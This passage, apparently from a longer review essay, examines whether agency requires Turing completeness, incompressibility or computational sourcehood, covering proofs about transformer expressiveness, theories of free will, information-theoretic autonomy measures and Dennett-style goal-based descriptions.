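Turing completeness isn't sufficient for agency, and Azadi doesn't claim that it is. Rule 110 and Conway's Game of Life are both Turing-complete, but neither has a goal. In the Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, players can arrange the cards so that the rules force every later move, leaving the players no choices, and the forced moves carry out the steps of a universal Turing machine.

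It is harder to say whether Turing completeness is necessary, because no physical machine has unlimited memory. A laptop with a terabyte of storage holds about 8 trillion bits, so strictly it is a finite automaton with an enormous number of states. Azadi acknowledges that his framework often assumes unbounded resources and that real systems don't have them. The definition of Turing completeness doesn't include this limit, so a laptop counts as Turing-complete, as does a person with a pencil and enough paper and time.

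But the chess program isn't Turing-complete even by that standard. Its programmer may have used a Turing-complete language, but the program only searches a fixed number of moves ahead and then stops. No position on the board would make it run some other program. It is still an agent under the goal-based definitions.

The part of Theorem 1 that holds depends on the phrase "arbitrary goals". No computer can achieve literally arbitrary goals, since one possible goal is to say correctly of every program whether it halts. But if an agent can carry out any computable task that somebody describes to it, then it can run a given program on a given input and report the result, so it must be Turing-complete, at least in combination with whatever memory it uses. This conclusion follows directly from the range of tasks and doesn't depend on the three conditions of autonomy. An agent with a narrower range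 of tasks doesn't need to be Turing-complete.

In Definition 13, Azadi denies that AI systems can have genuine agency, however complex they are, citing Johannes Jaeger's argument that algorithms cannot produce it. This is hard to reconcile with Definition 4, which many ordinary programs with memory and sensors meet. Whether AI systems are Turing-complete is a separate question, and researchers have proved a good deal about it.

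### What a transformer computes in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token (a word or word fragment) into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the list at each position with a weighted average of information from other positions. After the last layer, the model outputs one token. A longer text adds positions but no layers, so the number of steps that must happen in sequence stays the same.

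A single pass therefore resembles a circuit of fixed depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the consequences. The class AC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, if the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input's length. The class TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. One pass stays within AC⁰ if the transformer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and within TC⁰ if the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

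Circuits in AC⁰ provably cannot determine whether most of the bits in a long string are 1s. Most researchers believe TC⁰ is also much weaker than polynomial-time computation, but nobody has proved that the two differ. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), which contains the original result for TC⁰, attributes the restriction to transformers doing most of their work in parallel. Parallel processing is also what makes it practical to train models on a massive scale, so other designs that scale equally well will probably have similar limits.

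### Models that write out their steps

A language model can compute more if it writes intermediate steps before it answers, a technique called chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the text serves as memory and the number of successive steps is no longer fixed.

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how a model can use this to simulate a Turing machine. Each token the model writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the model adds up all the past movements to get the head's current position. It then finds the last step at which the head was in that position and looks up the symbol the machine wrote there.

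The gain from chain of thought depends on how many steps the model may write. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length, the model remains within AC⁰ or TC⁰, depending on its precision. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed that if the number can grow polynomially, a model with logarithmic precision and an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. With no limit on steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

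*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) contains one of the earliest proofs that transformers are Turing-complete. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) lists the crucial assumptions of such a proof as arbitrary precision, positional encodings (which mark each token's place in the sequence) and hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions. Transformers in practice use softmax attention, which gives every position at least a little weight. They also round their numbers to 16 or even 8 bits and have a fixed context window, which limits how much text they can process at once.

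Later proofs relax some of these assumptions. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) keep both the precision and the number of parameters constant. They treat the context window as a queue, in which the oldest token leaves as a new one arrives, and show that a window is equivalent to a Turing machine with tape proportional to the window's length. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) give the first proof for softmax attention. They simulate a machine that stores numbers in counters, because softmax attention is well suited to counting tokens. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) combine softmax attention with realistic rounding. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens,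 but longer computations require more and wider layers.

| Proof | Attention | Precision | What has to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* | Hardmax | Unlimited | Context window, with every token |
| Li and Wang | Hardmax | Constant | Context window, with the memory that the computation needs |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Grows with the running time | Context window, exponentially with the running time |
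| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | Almost constant | Context window, and the logarithm of the running time sets the model's depth and width |

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single transformer of constant size can compute any computable function with the right prompt, but acknowledges this limitation. Brösamle and Eckstein tested how the theory relates to practice by training small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles with a standard search algorithm. Models that regularly replaced their notes with a summary reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their notes failed once the text passed a certain length. Making those models larger helped, as the theory had suggested, while going from 16-bit to 32-bit precision made almost no difference. But the researchers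 also point out that transformers are hard to train on some tasks they can express in principle.

### Fixed models and external memory

All the proofs in the table need a growing context window. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that such proofs describe a family of transformers, with a larger one for each longer input. They argue that Turing completeness requires a single system that handles inputs of every length. They therefore study a transformer with a fixed window and fixed precision, and a context manager, the program that chooses which tokens the model receives at each step. The system's power depends mainly on this program.

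If the context manager replaces old text with a short summary whenever the window is full, the system is no more powerful than a finite automaton. It cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are the same, because a summary of limited size cannot preserve every detail of the first string. If the manager keeps all the text in a queue, removing one token from the front for each one it adds at the back, the system is equivalent to a Turing machine whose tape is proportional to the length of the input, because the queue never gets longer than the input. If the model may add two tokens for each one removed, the queue can grow without limit and the system can be Turing-complete. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) uses this kind of growing queue to argue that a language model needs no external memory to be universal.

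Brösamle and Eckstein prove that a model that summarises its notes can simulate any Turing machine up to a given memory limit. The model in their proof has to be larger if the memory limit is higher, so their result does not contradict that of Cui and colleagues, who keep the model fixed.

Memory that the model can read and write freely also makes the system Turing-complete. Schuurmans demonstrated this with Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an existing language model. A deterministic model that reads text of limited length is a finite automaton on its own. Schuurmans connected the model to an external memory and made it simulate the 15-state universal machine exactly, using only a fixed set of prompts and without changing its weights. The model acts as the machine's table and the memory as its tape, as in Azadi's construction. Cui and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a context manager that can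 run Python programs makes the system Turing-complete whatever model it contains.

An awkward consequence of requiring agents to be Turing-complete is that an engineer could end a system's agency by replacing its file of notes with an automatic summary, even if the system went on pursuing the same goal and succeeded just as often.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) infers from a proof of Turing completeness that nothing fundamental prevents transformers from tracking state correctly. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, show that this doesn't follow for a single fixed model, even one that can write an unlimited number of steps. For example, the sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers. No fixed transformer can get every one right at finite precision, because position encodings eventually repeat and very small attention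 weights round to zero.

Unlimited precision doesn't entirely solve the problem. For a transformer with L layers and a text of n tokens, Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one earlier token alters the result at the last position by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. With two layers, this limit shrinks 500-fold as the text grows from a thousand tokens to a million. But changing one digit of a long calculation can change the answer completely, so the model cannot keep a fixed margin of confidence in the correct answer as the text grows. Jiang and colleagues counter the shrinking influence of each token by multiplying the attention scores by log n. Whether a standard transformer with unlimited precision is Turing-complete without further assumptions remains open.

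Qiao and colleagues also prove that an agent built from finite-precision transformers can be Turing-complete. One transformer decides whether to continue, another carries out a single step, and simple tools update an external memory between steps. They also compared language models that answered in one response with the same models in a loop, using 1,300 arithmetic expressions. In the loop, the model chose the next operation and calculated its result, and a program that did no arithmetic itself wrote that result back into the expression.

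GLM4.5-air, one of the three models, answered 73% of the expressions correctly in a single response and 83% in the loop. For expressions with 30 operations, the loop raised its accuracy by 35 percentage points and the accuracy of the two smaller models by 18 and 23. On short expressions, the loop sometimes made no difference or lowered accuracy, since a mistake in any round makes the final answer wrong. Thirty operations fit easily into the context window of all three models, so the experiment is evidence that external memory makes long calculations more reliable, but it doesn't test universality.

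## Can a program be the source of its own actions?

Incompressibility and Turing completeness are both attempts to make precise the simpler idea that an agent's actions come from the agent and not from something outside it. Philosophers call this property sourcehood. A stone dropped from a tower lacks it, because gravity and the tower's height determine where the stone will be. But if the laws of nature are deterministic, those laws and the state of the world long ago also determine everything people do, so it is hard to say in what sense people are the source of their actions.

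Chance doesn't solve the problem. If someone flips a coin to choose between two restaurants, the choice depends on the coin rather than on them. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, recounts how the physicists Arthur Eddington and Arthur Compton looked to quantum randomness for the freedom in free will and later backed away from the idea. Compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist even in a deterministic world, therefore need an account of sourcehood that doesn't depend on chance. Some researchers have looked for one in the theory of computation.

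### Why a deterministic decider can seem free

Wolfram explains the appearance of free will with computational irreducibility. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, quote his suspicion that the parts of the brain follow definite laws while its overall behaviour is an irreducible computation. If so, even the person making a decision has no quicker way to learn the outcome than to go through the whole process, and the decision feels open until then.

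Lloyd proves this idea for deciders, which are programs that answer yes-or-no questions. If deciders have unlimited time, no program can predict every decider's answer to every question, because it would have to determine whether the decider ever answers, which is the halting problem. Real decisions have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders that have a limited number of steps, and he counts a failure to answer by the deadline as a no. A predictor can then always succeed by running the decider until the deadline, but no predictor can meet the same deadline in every case.

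The proof adds a deadline to Turing's halting argument. If a fast enough predictor existed, we could build a decider that takes a number k, uses the predictor to predict how decider k answers question k, and gives the opposite answer. This decider would also meet the deadline, so it would have a number of its own, and on the question with that number it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. Any general method of prediction must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider it predicts.

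Lloyd concludes that predicting a decision takes, on average, at least as much effort as making it. His proof shows only that no method is fast for every decider and every question, so a particular decider may still be easy to predict. Lloyd used to study the menu of a Santa Fe restaurant at length, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew he would order the same half plate of chile rellenos. The proof also measures effort in steps rather than seconds, so a faster computer could simulate a decider and finish first. Lloyd accepts that a neuroscientist might predict someone's decision before that person knew it. The decision would still be open from the decider's own point of view, and his argument requires only that.

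His "Turing test" for free will consists of four questions that a system asks about itself:

- Am I a decider, meaning something that takes in information, processes it and issues a decision?
- Do I decide by a kind of reasoning that a computer could in principle simulate?
- Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
- Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

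A system that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat is a decider, but too simple to model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system meets the criteria. It decides which programs run and when to interrupt them, it has to allocate memory to itself and other programs, and it can carry out any computation if someone keeps adding memory.

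The test concerns only whether a system would believe itself free. Lloyd notes that a trivial device could be wired to answer yes, yes, yes, no, and that nobody would have to believe it. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected more generally to Wolfram that a will that appears free need not be free, and Krumm and Müller take this objection as their starting point. The lack of a shortcut limits predictors, and it may limit them just as much for a storm as for a person.

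### Sourcehood without a time limit

Krumm and Müller illustrate their alternative with a cook named John, who decides each morning what to make for breakfast. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup; other mornings he remembers travelling in Vietnam and makes pho. One evening, scientists scan John and his apartment in perfect detail, load the data into a powerful computer and lock it in a safe. The computer simulates the night and the morning, and correctly outputs that John makes the omelette. The scientists tell John that his feelings that morning made no difference, since what happened in the safe depended only on the state of his apartment the night before.

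Krumm and Müller conclude that the computer's speed is irrelevant to whether John acted freely, so it makes no difference whether it finished before or after breakfast. His freedom depends instead on whether the computer could have arrived at the omelette without anything in it that corresponded to John's memory of his wife. If it could have used some unrelated method, John has reason to worry that his thoughts had no effect on his decision. But perhaps every successful simulation has to contain a counterpart of those thoughts. In that case, John can identify himself with the pattern of thoughts and feelings rather than the particular matter in his skull. On that view, the same agent produced the decision in the kitchen and in the safe.

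Krumm and Müller call this property computational sourcehood. A process has it if reproducing its outputs typically requires an almost exact, step-by-step simulation that contains all the functionally relevant features of the process. Irreducibility mainly means that no one can speed a process up. A predictor that took a thousand times as long as John and used a completely different method would not be evidence against irreducibility. It would count against sourcehood, however, because it would show that John's thoughts were dispensable.

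### When does one computation contain another?

The difficulty is to say exactly what it means for a simulation to contain the original. Krumm and Müller represent John as a Turing machine T and the computer in the safe as a universal machine U. If U receives a description p of T followed by an input x, it produces the same output as T does on x. Let c(T, x, t) be the configuration of T after t steps on input x, which includes everything on its tapes, its internal state and the positions of its heads. U simulates T step by step if there is a read-out function φ, from some permitted set, such that

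c(T, x, t) = φ(c(U, px, τ(t)))

for every step t, where τ(t) is the time at which U has reached step t of the simulation. In words, somebody who watches U and applies φ to what they see can recover the whole history of T in order.

Textbook universal machines work this way. The one Krumm and Müller examine keeps an encoded copy of T's tape, a copy of T's table of rules and a record of T's current state. In each cycle, it looks up the applicable rule and updates the copy. The read-out function only has to translate the code.

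Their first conjecture, that every universal machine simulates every Turing machine step by step, is false. A Turing machine could take an input of n bits, compute the prime number in position 2ⁿ, and then halt without any output. For a 20-bit input, this is roughly the millionth prime. An engineer could modify a textbook universal machine to recognise the description of this wasteful machine and halt immediately. The modified machine is still universal because it gets every output right, but it skips the prime computation. Adding unused internal states to the wasteful machine produces infinitely many further exceptions.

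Krumm and Müller therefore restrict the conjecture to a large class of machines that are neither trivial nor extremely wasteful. Whether this version is true, or even meaningful, depends on which read-out functions are permitted. They prove that three natural choices fail:

- If the only permitted function leaves the configuration unchanged, a machine can simulate only machines whose configurations match its own at every step. No ordinary universal machine simulates anything else, because its tape starts with the description p as well as the input x.
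- If φ can be any computable function that always gives a result, then a clock simulates everything. The clock is a machine that ignores its input and counts steps. The read-out function takes the time t from the clock and the input x from its tape, runs T for t steps and reports the result.
- If φ may take only as long as is proportional to the size of the configuration it reads, the clock still simulates everything. A clock that has written a million 1s on its tape gives the read-out function enough time to run T for a million steps. A stricter limit would not leave the function enough time to read the configuration.

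Accepting the clock would be like saying that a kitchen clock predicted John's breakfast because someone who knew the time and had a full scan of John could have worked it out.

Limiting φ to simple functions also excludes some cases that should count. Krumm and Müller describe a universal machine that simulates T but encrypts the contents of T's work tape, apart from the one or two cells it currently needs. The key is a sequence of bits that take exponentially longer to compute further along the tape. The machine goes through every step of T's computation, but no simple function could recover T's configuration from it. This argument is informal and rests on three explicit assumptions, including that there is no indirect way around the encryption.

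Finally, Krumm and Müller propose requiring φ to preserve structure instead of being simple. Suppose that φ maps a configuration of U to a configuration of T. For any slightly different configuration of T, there should be a slightly different configuration of U that φ maps to it. Textbook machines meet this condition, since changing one symbol on T's tape means changing a few symbols in the encoded copy. The encrypting machine appears to meet it as well, because flipping a bit of T's tape flips one bit of the encrypted version. The clock doesn't meet it. Krumm and Müller show that two configurations of T may differ by a single bit while the distance between the corresponding configurations of the clock grows faster than any computable function.

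This result relies on measuring distance by counting differing symbols, and they doubt that this measure is the right one in general. They leave open how to define closeness, which machines belong to the large class, and whether the conjecture is true.

Proving the conjecture would still leave it uncertain whether John is the source of his actions. Krumm and Müller acknowledged in 2021 that the machines that need step-by-step simulation may differ from one universal machine to another, so John might be the source of his actions relative to only some computers. The conjecture also covers only universal machines, which have to reproduce the outputs of every possible program. Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch from his habits, probably without reproducing his deliberations over the menu. If such everyday predictions count, many human decisions lack sourcehood. If they don't, someone needs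 to explain why the predictor in the safe should be treated differently from Lloyd's wife.

Sourcehood also wouldn't single out agents. A program that computes Rule 110 row by row is as good a candidate for the large class as John is, and it has no goals. This is no objection to Krumm and Müller, who intend to formalise only one aspect of free agency, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to define agents by sourcehood. Azadi's Definition 7 adds biological conditions to computational sourcehood. These could exclude Rule 110, but they don't establish what it takes for a predictor to contain a copy of the system, so the original difficulty remains.

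### How much of the next state comes from inside

A statistical approach avoids asking how a predictor works. In 2008, Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost proposed measuring a system's autonomy by how much its own past contributes to its next state once the influence of the environment has been taken out. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives a formula of this kind. If Sₙ is the state of the system at step n and Eₙ is the state of the environment, autonomy is

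A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ) = H(Sₙ₊₁ | Eₙ) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Eₙ).

Here H(X | Y) is the entropy of X that remains, on average, when the observer knows Y. The first term is large if the environment doesn't determine what the system does next. The second is small if the system's own state determines most of what the environment doesn't. A system scores highly only if both conditions hold, so randomness alone doesn't raise the score.

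If the coin-flipping device's state is its latest move, its next move has an entropy of 1 bit given the environment, and still 1 bit given both the environment and the latest move, so its autonomy is 1 − 1 = 0. This is a clear improvement on Kolmogorov complexity, which gave the device the highest possible score.

But the result changes if the device's state is its position. After 100 flips, the position has an entropy of about 4.4 bits. Knowing the previous position reduces this to 1 bit, so the device's autonomy is about 3.4 bits, and it rises by another bit every time the number of flips quadruples. Moving around for longer doesn't make the device more of an agent, because its position just carries over from one step to the next.

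Replacing the coin with a pseudorandom generator has an even larger effect. Suppose the generator has a random 256-bit internal state that counts as part of the system, and that it updates this state without losing information. An observer who knows only the environment is missing all 256 bits of the next state, but the current state determines it completely. The device's autonomy is therefore 256 bits, although no efficient test could tell its moves from those of the original.

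The ordinary thermostat scores zero, since the room's temperature fully determines whether the heater is on. The thermostat with one bit of memory scores higher. If the room is between 19 and 21 °C half of the time, and the heater is equally likely to be on or off at those temperatures, the memory supplies 1 bit half of the time, so the thermostat's autonomy is half a bit. Yet both thermostats pursue the same goal equally well. The formula counts memory regardless of its purpose, so an untouched coin that is equally likely to be lying heads or tails up scores a full bit by staying as it is.

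The formula also attributes to the environment anything that can be predicted from either the system or the environment. For example, if two clocks always show the same time, and one is the system and the other its environment, the second clock's reading is enough to predict the first clock's next reading. The first clock's autonomy is therefore zero, even though each clock runs on its own spring. In the same way, an animal would lose credit for an internal clock that matched the sun perfectly.

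An alternative measure, A*, attributes to the system everything that its own past predicts, so that A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ). This corrects the result for the clocks but can fail in other cases. Suppose a switch keeps its position when the environment sends a 0 and flips when it sends a 1, and both signals are equally likely. Neither the switch's position nor the signal alone helps predict the next position, but together they determine it. For this switch, A is 1 bit and A* is zero. *The Information Theory of Individuality* calls such cases complementary or synergistic, and it interprets the difference A* − A as a sign that a system contains information about its environment while remaining fairly independent of it. This difference is large for the clock and might also be large for an animal with a good internal model of its surroundings.

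These formulas apply to any program with internal states, as long as someone has first decided what counts as the system and what as its environment. None of them depends on whether the system is alive.

### The argument that no algorithm can be an agent

Several theorists reject the whole approach because they think organisms do something that no program can do. Jaeger and colleagues argued in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) that agency and cognition are "fundamentally not computational". Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman made a related argument in 2022. Their reasoning has three main premises.

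One argument is that organisms face ill-defined problems. An algorithm needs a problem that somebody has already defined, with specified inputs and a specified kind of answer. An animal in a forest has no such definition to work from, and must pick out which of the countless features of its surroundings matter before it can solve anything. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realisation and argue that no algorithm can fully capture it.

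Another premise is that nobody can list an organism's possible actions in advance. A screwdriver can drive screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape mud off a boot, and no rule seems to generate the rest of its uses. An object's uses depend on the organism's goals, which change as the organism acts. According to this argument, a program can only search a space of possibilities that its programmer has defined.

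The remaining premise is that organisms make themselves, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoiesis. In a living cell, a network of chemical reactions produces the membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. Jaeger and colleagues argue that because a cell has to keep rebuilding itself to exist, it has goals of its own, whereas a machine's goals come from its designer.

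The premise about unlisted possibilities proves less than it seems to, because a program doesn't need a list of the cases it will meet. The chess program plays sensibly in positions nobody has seen, because its rule applies to any position. A defender can reply that the rules of chess fix the set of positions beforehand, while nothing fixes the set of uses for a screwdriver. But when a person thinks of a new use, the thinking happens through physical events in a brain. Lloyd argues that a computer can in principle simulate the known laws of physics, if we add a source of random numbers for quantum events. If he is right, some program would go through the same events and arrive at the same new use, even though nobody had described it in advance. The same reply applies to relevance realisation.

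Defenders of the argument then have two options. They can say that organisms depend on physical processes that no computer can simulate, a claim that needs evidence from physics. Or they can accept that a computer can simulate an organism but deny that the simulation is an agent, perhaps because it doesn't build its own body. In that case they no longer claim that programs can't do what organisms do.

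Cells manufacture themselves and programs don't, but whether this difference matters for agency is disputed. Self-manufacture may explain where an organism's goals come from without showing that goals from another source don't count. Under the goal-based definitions, the chess program steers towards checkmate whether its goal came from evolution or a programmer. The biological tradition is also divided. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) describes a modern school of autopoietic theory that regards the apparent purposes of simple organisms as an illusion of human observers. The paper also discusses Bittorio, a ring-shaped cellular automaton that Varela and his colleagues presented as a minimal autonomous system. Bittorio's own organisation determines which disturbances change its configuration. It doesn't manufacture its cells, but it shows that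 at least some of what this tradition calls autonomy can run on a computer.

### Is there anything non-computable in an organism?

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are open to the hypothesis that life or mind has a non-algorithmic component. They think cognitive science has tacitly treated the limits of Turing machines as the limits of cognition, and they see agency as the clearest problem for this assumption. If every cognitive process is computable, and therefore follows mechanically from earlier causes, they don't see how a mind could make any difference to what happens, and our experience of agency would have to be false.

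They also give strong reasons for doubt. An organism survives only if it responds to similar conditions in consistent ways, and algorithms describe exactly this kind of consistent mechanism. Anything that departed from such mechanisms would tend to destroy the order life depends on, so a non-computable component could presumably play only a very small part. No one has shown that undecidability exists in nature, either. The proofs that certain physical systems are undecidable all rely on some form of infinity, such as unlimited space or precision, and real systems may have neither.

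Their example of a non-computable physical process is radioactive decay, which happens at random. But randomness isn't hard to add to a machine. If the coin-flipping device used a Geiger counter and a lump of uranium instead of a coin, it would contain a non-computable process and still have no goal.

In a more interesting example from robotics, Garvie and colleagues used an evolutionary search to design analogue circuits that steered a robot by sight. The search adjusted the sizes of individual transistors on a configurable chip and the connections between them. The resulting circuits relied on electrical side effects peculiar to the chip, so they worked much worse on another chip or even on a different part of the same one. Attempts to reproduce their behaviour with an equivalent algorithm or a simplified circuit failed. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands find it hard to imagine an account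 of these circuits that leaves out their detailed physics.

The experiment shows that such a circuit is difficult to model, but it doesn't show that no computer could model it. A simulation that included enough of the physics might succeed. If the circuits did go beyond computation, they would be evidence against the view that only living things can have whatever agency requires, because the circuits are artefacts.

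Azadi relies on Jaeger to deny agency to AI. This conflicts with his own Definition 4 and also with his use of irreducibility and Turing completeness to explain agency, since both are properties of computations. If Jaeger is right that organisms aren't computational, Azadi has no reason to expect theorems about computation to explain their agency. He could avoid this problem by treating organisms as computational, but then Jaeger's argument would give him no reason to exclude AI.

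### Choice at one level, determinism at another

Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) offers a way out of the dilemma that Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe. List proposes three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, meaning that it acts towards goals on the basis of something like beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have alternative courses of action, and its beliefs, desires or intentions must be what makes the difference to its actions. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to describe it in this way. He adapts this method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but treats a good explanation as evidence that the agency is real, not as all there is to agency.

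List argues that a system with deterministic hardware can still be indeterministic at the level of its choices, with more than one action open to it, because what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a chess program chooses between two equally good moves by looking at the last digit of the computer's clock. A full description of the hardware, including the clock, leaves only one possible move, while a description of the position and the program's goal leaves both open. List argues that the second description is the relevant one for questions about agency, just as a political scientist explains a vote by the voter's options and preferences without mentioning neurons.

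His condition on causal control answers the worry that a mind makes no difference. When someone votes by raising an arm, the intention to vote is the cause that matters if the arm would have stayed down without it, and would still have gone up with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. A description of one exact brain state usually fails the first requirement, because the person could have had the same intention with a few neurons in a different state. The intention doesn't need to interrupt the chain of physical causes, since physical brain states implement it. The same reasoning would apply to an AI system's goal if changes in the goal reliably went with changes in the system's behaviour.

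Critics can object that these alternatives exist only because the description leaves things out. The tie-breaking program seems to have two options because we ignore the clock. If the program always took the alphabetically first move instead, the position and the program's rule would determine the move even at List's preferred level.

List's treatment of Martin Luther suggests how he might answer. Luther reportedly said he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Catholic Church. Dennett once used the case to argue that a free choice doesn't require alternatives. List thinks Luther did have an alternative, recanting, but could not take it without giving up his values. Similarly, the chess program has about 30 legal moves and rejects all but one because of how it scores positions. On this reading, having alternatives means having options to evaluate, even if the evaluation always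 comes out the same way.

This removes the link between freedom and unpredictability that Wolfram and Lloyd started from. List argues that unpredictability isn't necessary for free will and doesn't even help it. People often act for intelligible reasons, and an observer who knows those reasons can usually predict what they will do.

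## Is an agent a system that is shorter to describe by its goal?

List argues that people become easier to predict once an observer knows their reasons. If so, the incompressibility requirement may be backwards. Under the opposite definition, a system is an agent to the extent that naming its goal shortens the description of what it does. In chess, for example, it takes about 5 bits to record one of about 30 legal moves. Dennett (1991) estimates in *Real Patterns* that an observer who treats the opponent as a rational player can usually rule out nine moves in ten. If the remaining three are equally likely, recording the choice takes only about 1.6 bits.

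### Real patterns

An observer who takes what Dennett calls the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what it ought to do given both. An observer who takes the physical stance applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. This works well for planets, but nobody could use it to predict whether a friend will come to dinner.

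Dennett uses images of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, to explain what makes a pattern real. Each row starts with ten black dots, then alternates between ten white and ten black, so the image has five black bars. A program then changes some of the dots at random. Sending the finished image dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the program changes only nine dots, describing the bars and listing the nine exceptions, at about 10 bits each, is much shorter. If it changes a quarter of the dots, an efficient code for the exceptions takes about 730 bits, so the description is still shorter than the dot-by-dot list. If it changes half of them, describing the bars no longer shortens the message. For Dennett, a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description. He thinks beliefs and goals are real in this sense, even if no separate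 structures in the brain correspond to them.

One of his examples is a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, which is possible because the Game of Life is Turing-complete. An observer could predict the computer's next move by updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could instead work out the best move from the position. This shortcut can fail if the program plays badly or if stray cells drift in and break the machine. It mostly saves computation rather than description length, since the rule of the Game of Life already fits in a few lines. The difference between a short description and a quick prediction matters a great deal for the formal versions of the definition.

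Two observers may also settle on different patterns. One might use a simple account of somebody's character and accept many errors, while the other uses a complicated account and makes fewer. Both can make money by betting on what the person will do, even though they sometimes bet against each other. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which account is correct.

### From stances to probabilities

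*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice of stance into a calculation. An observer uses the observations o₁…o_t that a system receives and the actions a₁…a_t that it takes to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

A device, in their terms, is a rule that goes directly from the history to a probability for each possible next action. The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, and so averages over a whole set of them:

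M_d = Σ w_d · P(a₁…a_t | o₁…o_t, d).

The weight w_d is the prior probability of device d, and the weights add up to 1.

An agent is a goal combined with a planner. The goal is a utility function u, which gives every history a score between 0 and 1. The planner finds the actions with the highest expected total of future scores, counting distant scores for less. Since real agents make mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, and then over goals:

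M_g = Σ w_u · P(a₁…a_t | o₁…o_t, u).

If the observer initially thinks that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues suggest covering every computable device by giving each device d the weight w_d = 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of the program for d. A 30-bit program that predicts every action with certainty contributes 2^−30 to M_d. If its predictions leave 5 bits of uncertainty about what the system did, it contributes 2^−35. With similar weights for goals, the more probable stance is roughly the one with the shorter total description, and a 10-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one.

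Orseau and colleagues also apply the idea informally to some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a thrown stone "wants" to reach the ground leaves its curved path unexplained, so Newton's laws are the better description. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without search, is better described by its goal, which is simply to win at Go, because a mechanical description is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

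The thermostat is a borderline case because the descriptions "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally long. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would exclude it by adding the condition that talk of thoughts and wants is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat's episodes already share an obvious mechanical description.

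### Ten trips across a grid

An invented example shows how the comparison works in bits. A system makes ten trips across a 16-by-16 grid, each from a different starting cell to the same final cell. Every trip takes 20 moves, and the walls leave only one shortest route from each start. The observer already knows the layout and the starting cells.

Recording a move as up, down, left or right takes 2 bits, so a list of all 200 moves takes 400 bits. The alternative is to name the destination, which takes 8 bits for one of 256 cells, and add a planner that finds shortest routes. Assuming the planner takes 150 bits, the total is 158 bits.

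After one trip, the list takes 40 bits and is much shorter than the goal description. After four trips, the list takes 160 bits and the goal description takes 158. Each further trip adds 40 bits to the list, while the goal description stays the same length.

The saving would be smaller if the goal did not determine every move. On a grid without walls, a trip of ten cells across and ten cells up has 184,756 shortest routes. Specifying one of them takes about 17.5 bits, so describing ten such trips would take 158 + 175 = 333 bits.

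A list of moves is also the crudest kind of device. A table with one move for each of the 256 cells takes 512 bits and covers any number of future trips. Much shorter rules are possible if the layout is simple. Suppose all ten trips start from the same cell and follow a winding corridor with no side passages. A device could store the 20 moves once and repeat them, which takes about 50 bits. It could also go straight until it meets a wall, then turn whichever way is open. If that rule takes 30 bits, it is shorter than both the list and the goal description, so the system looks like a device even though it reaches the same cell every time.

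### Paths in a small grid world

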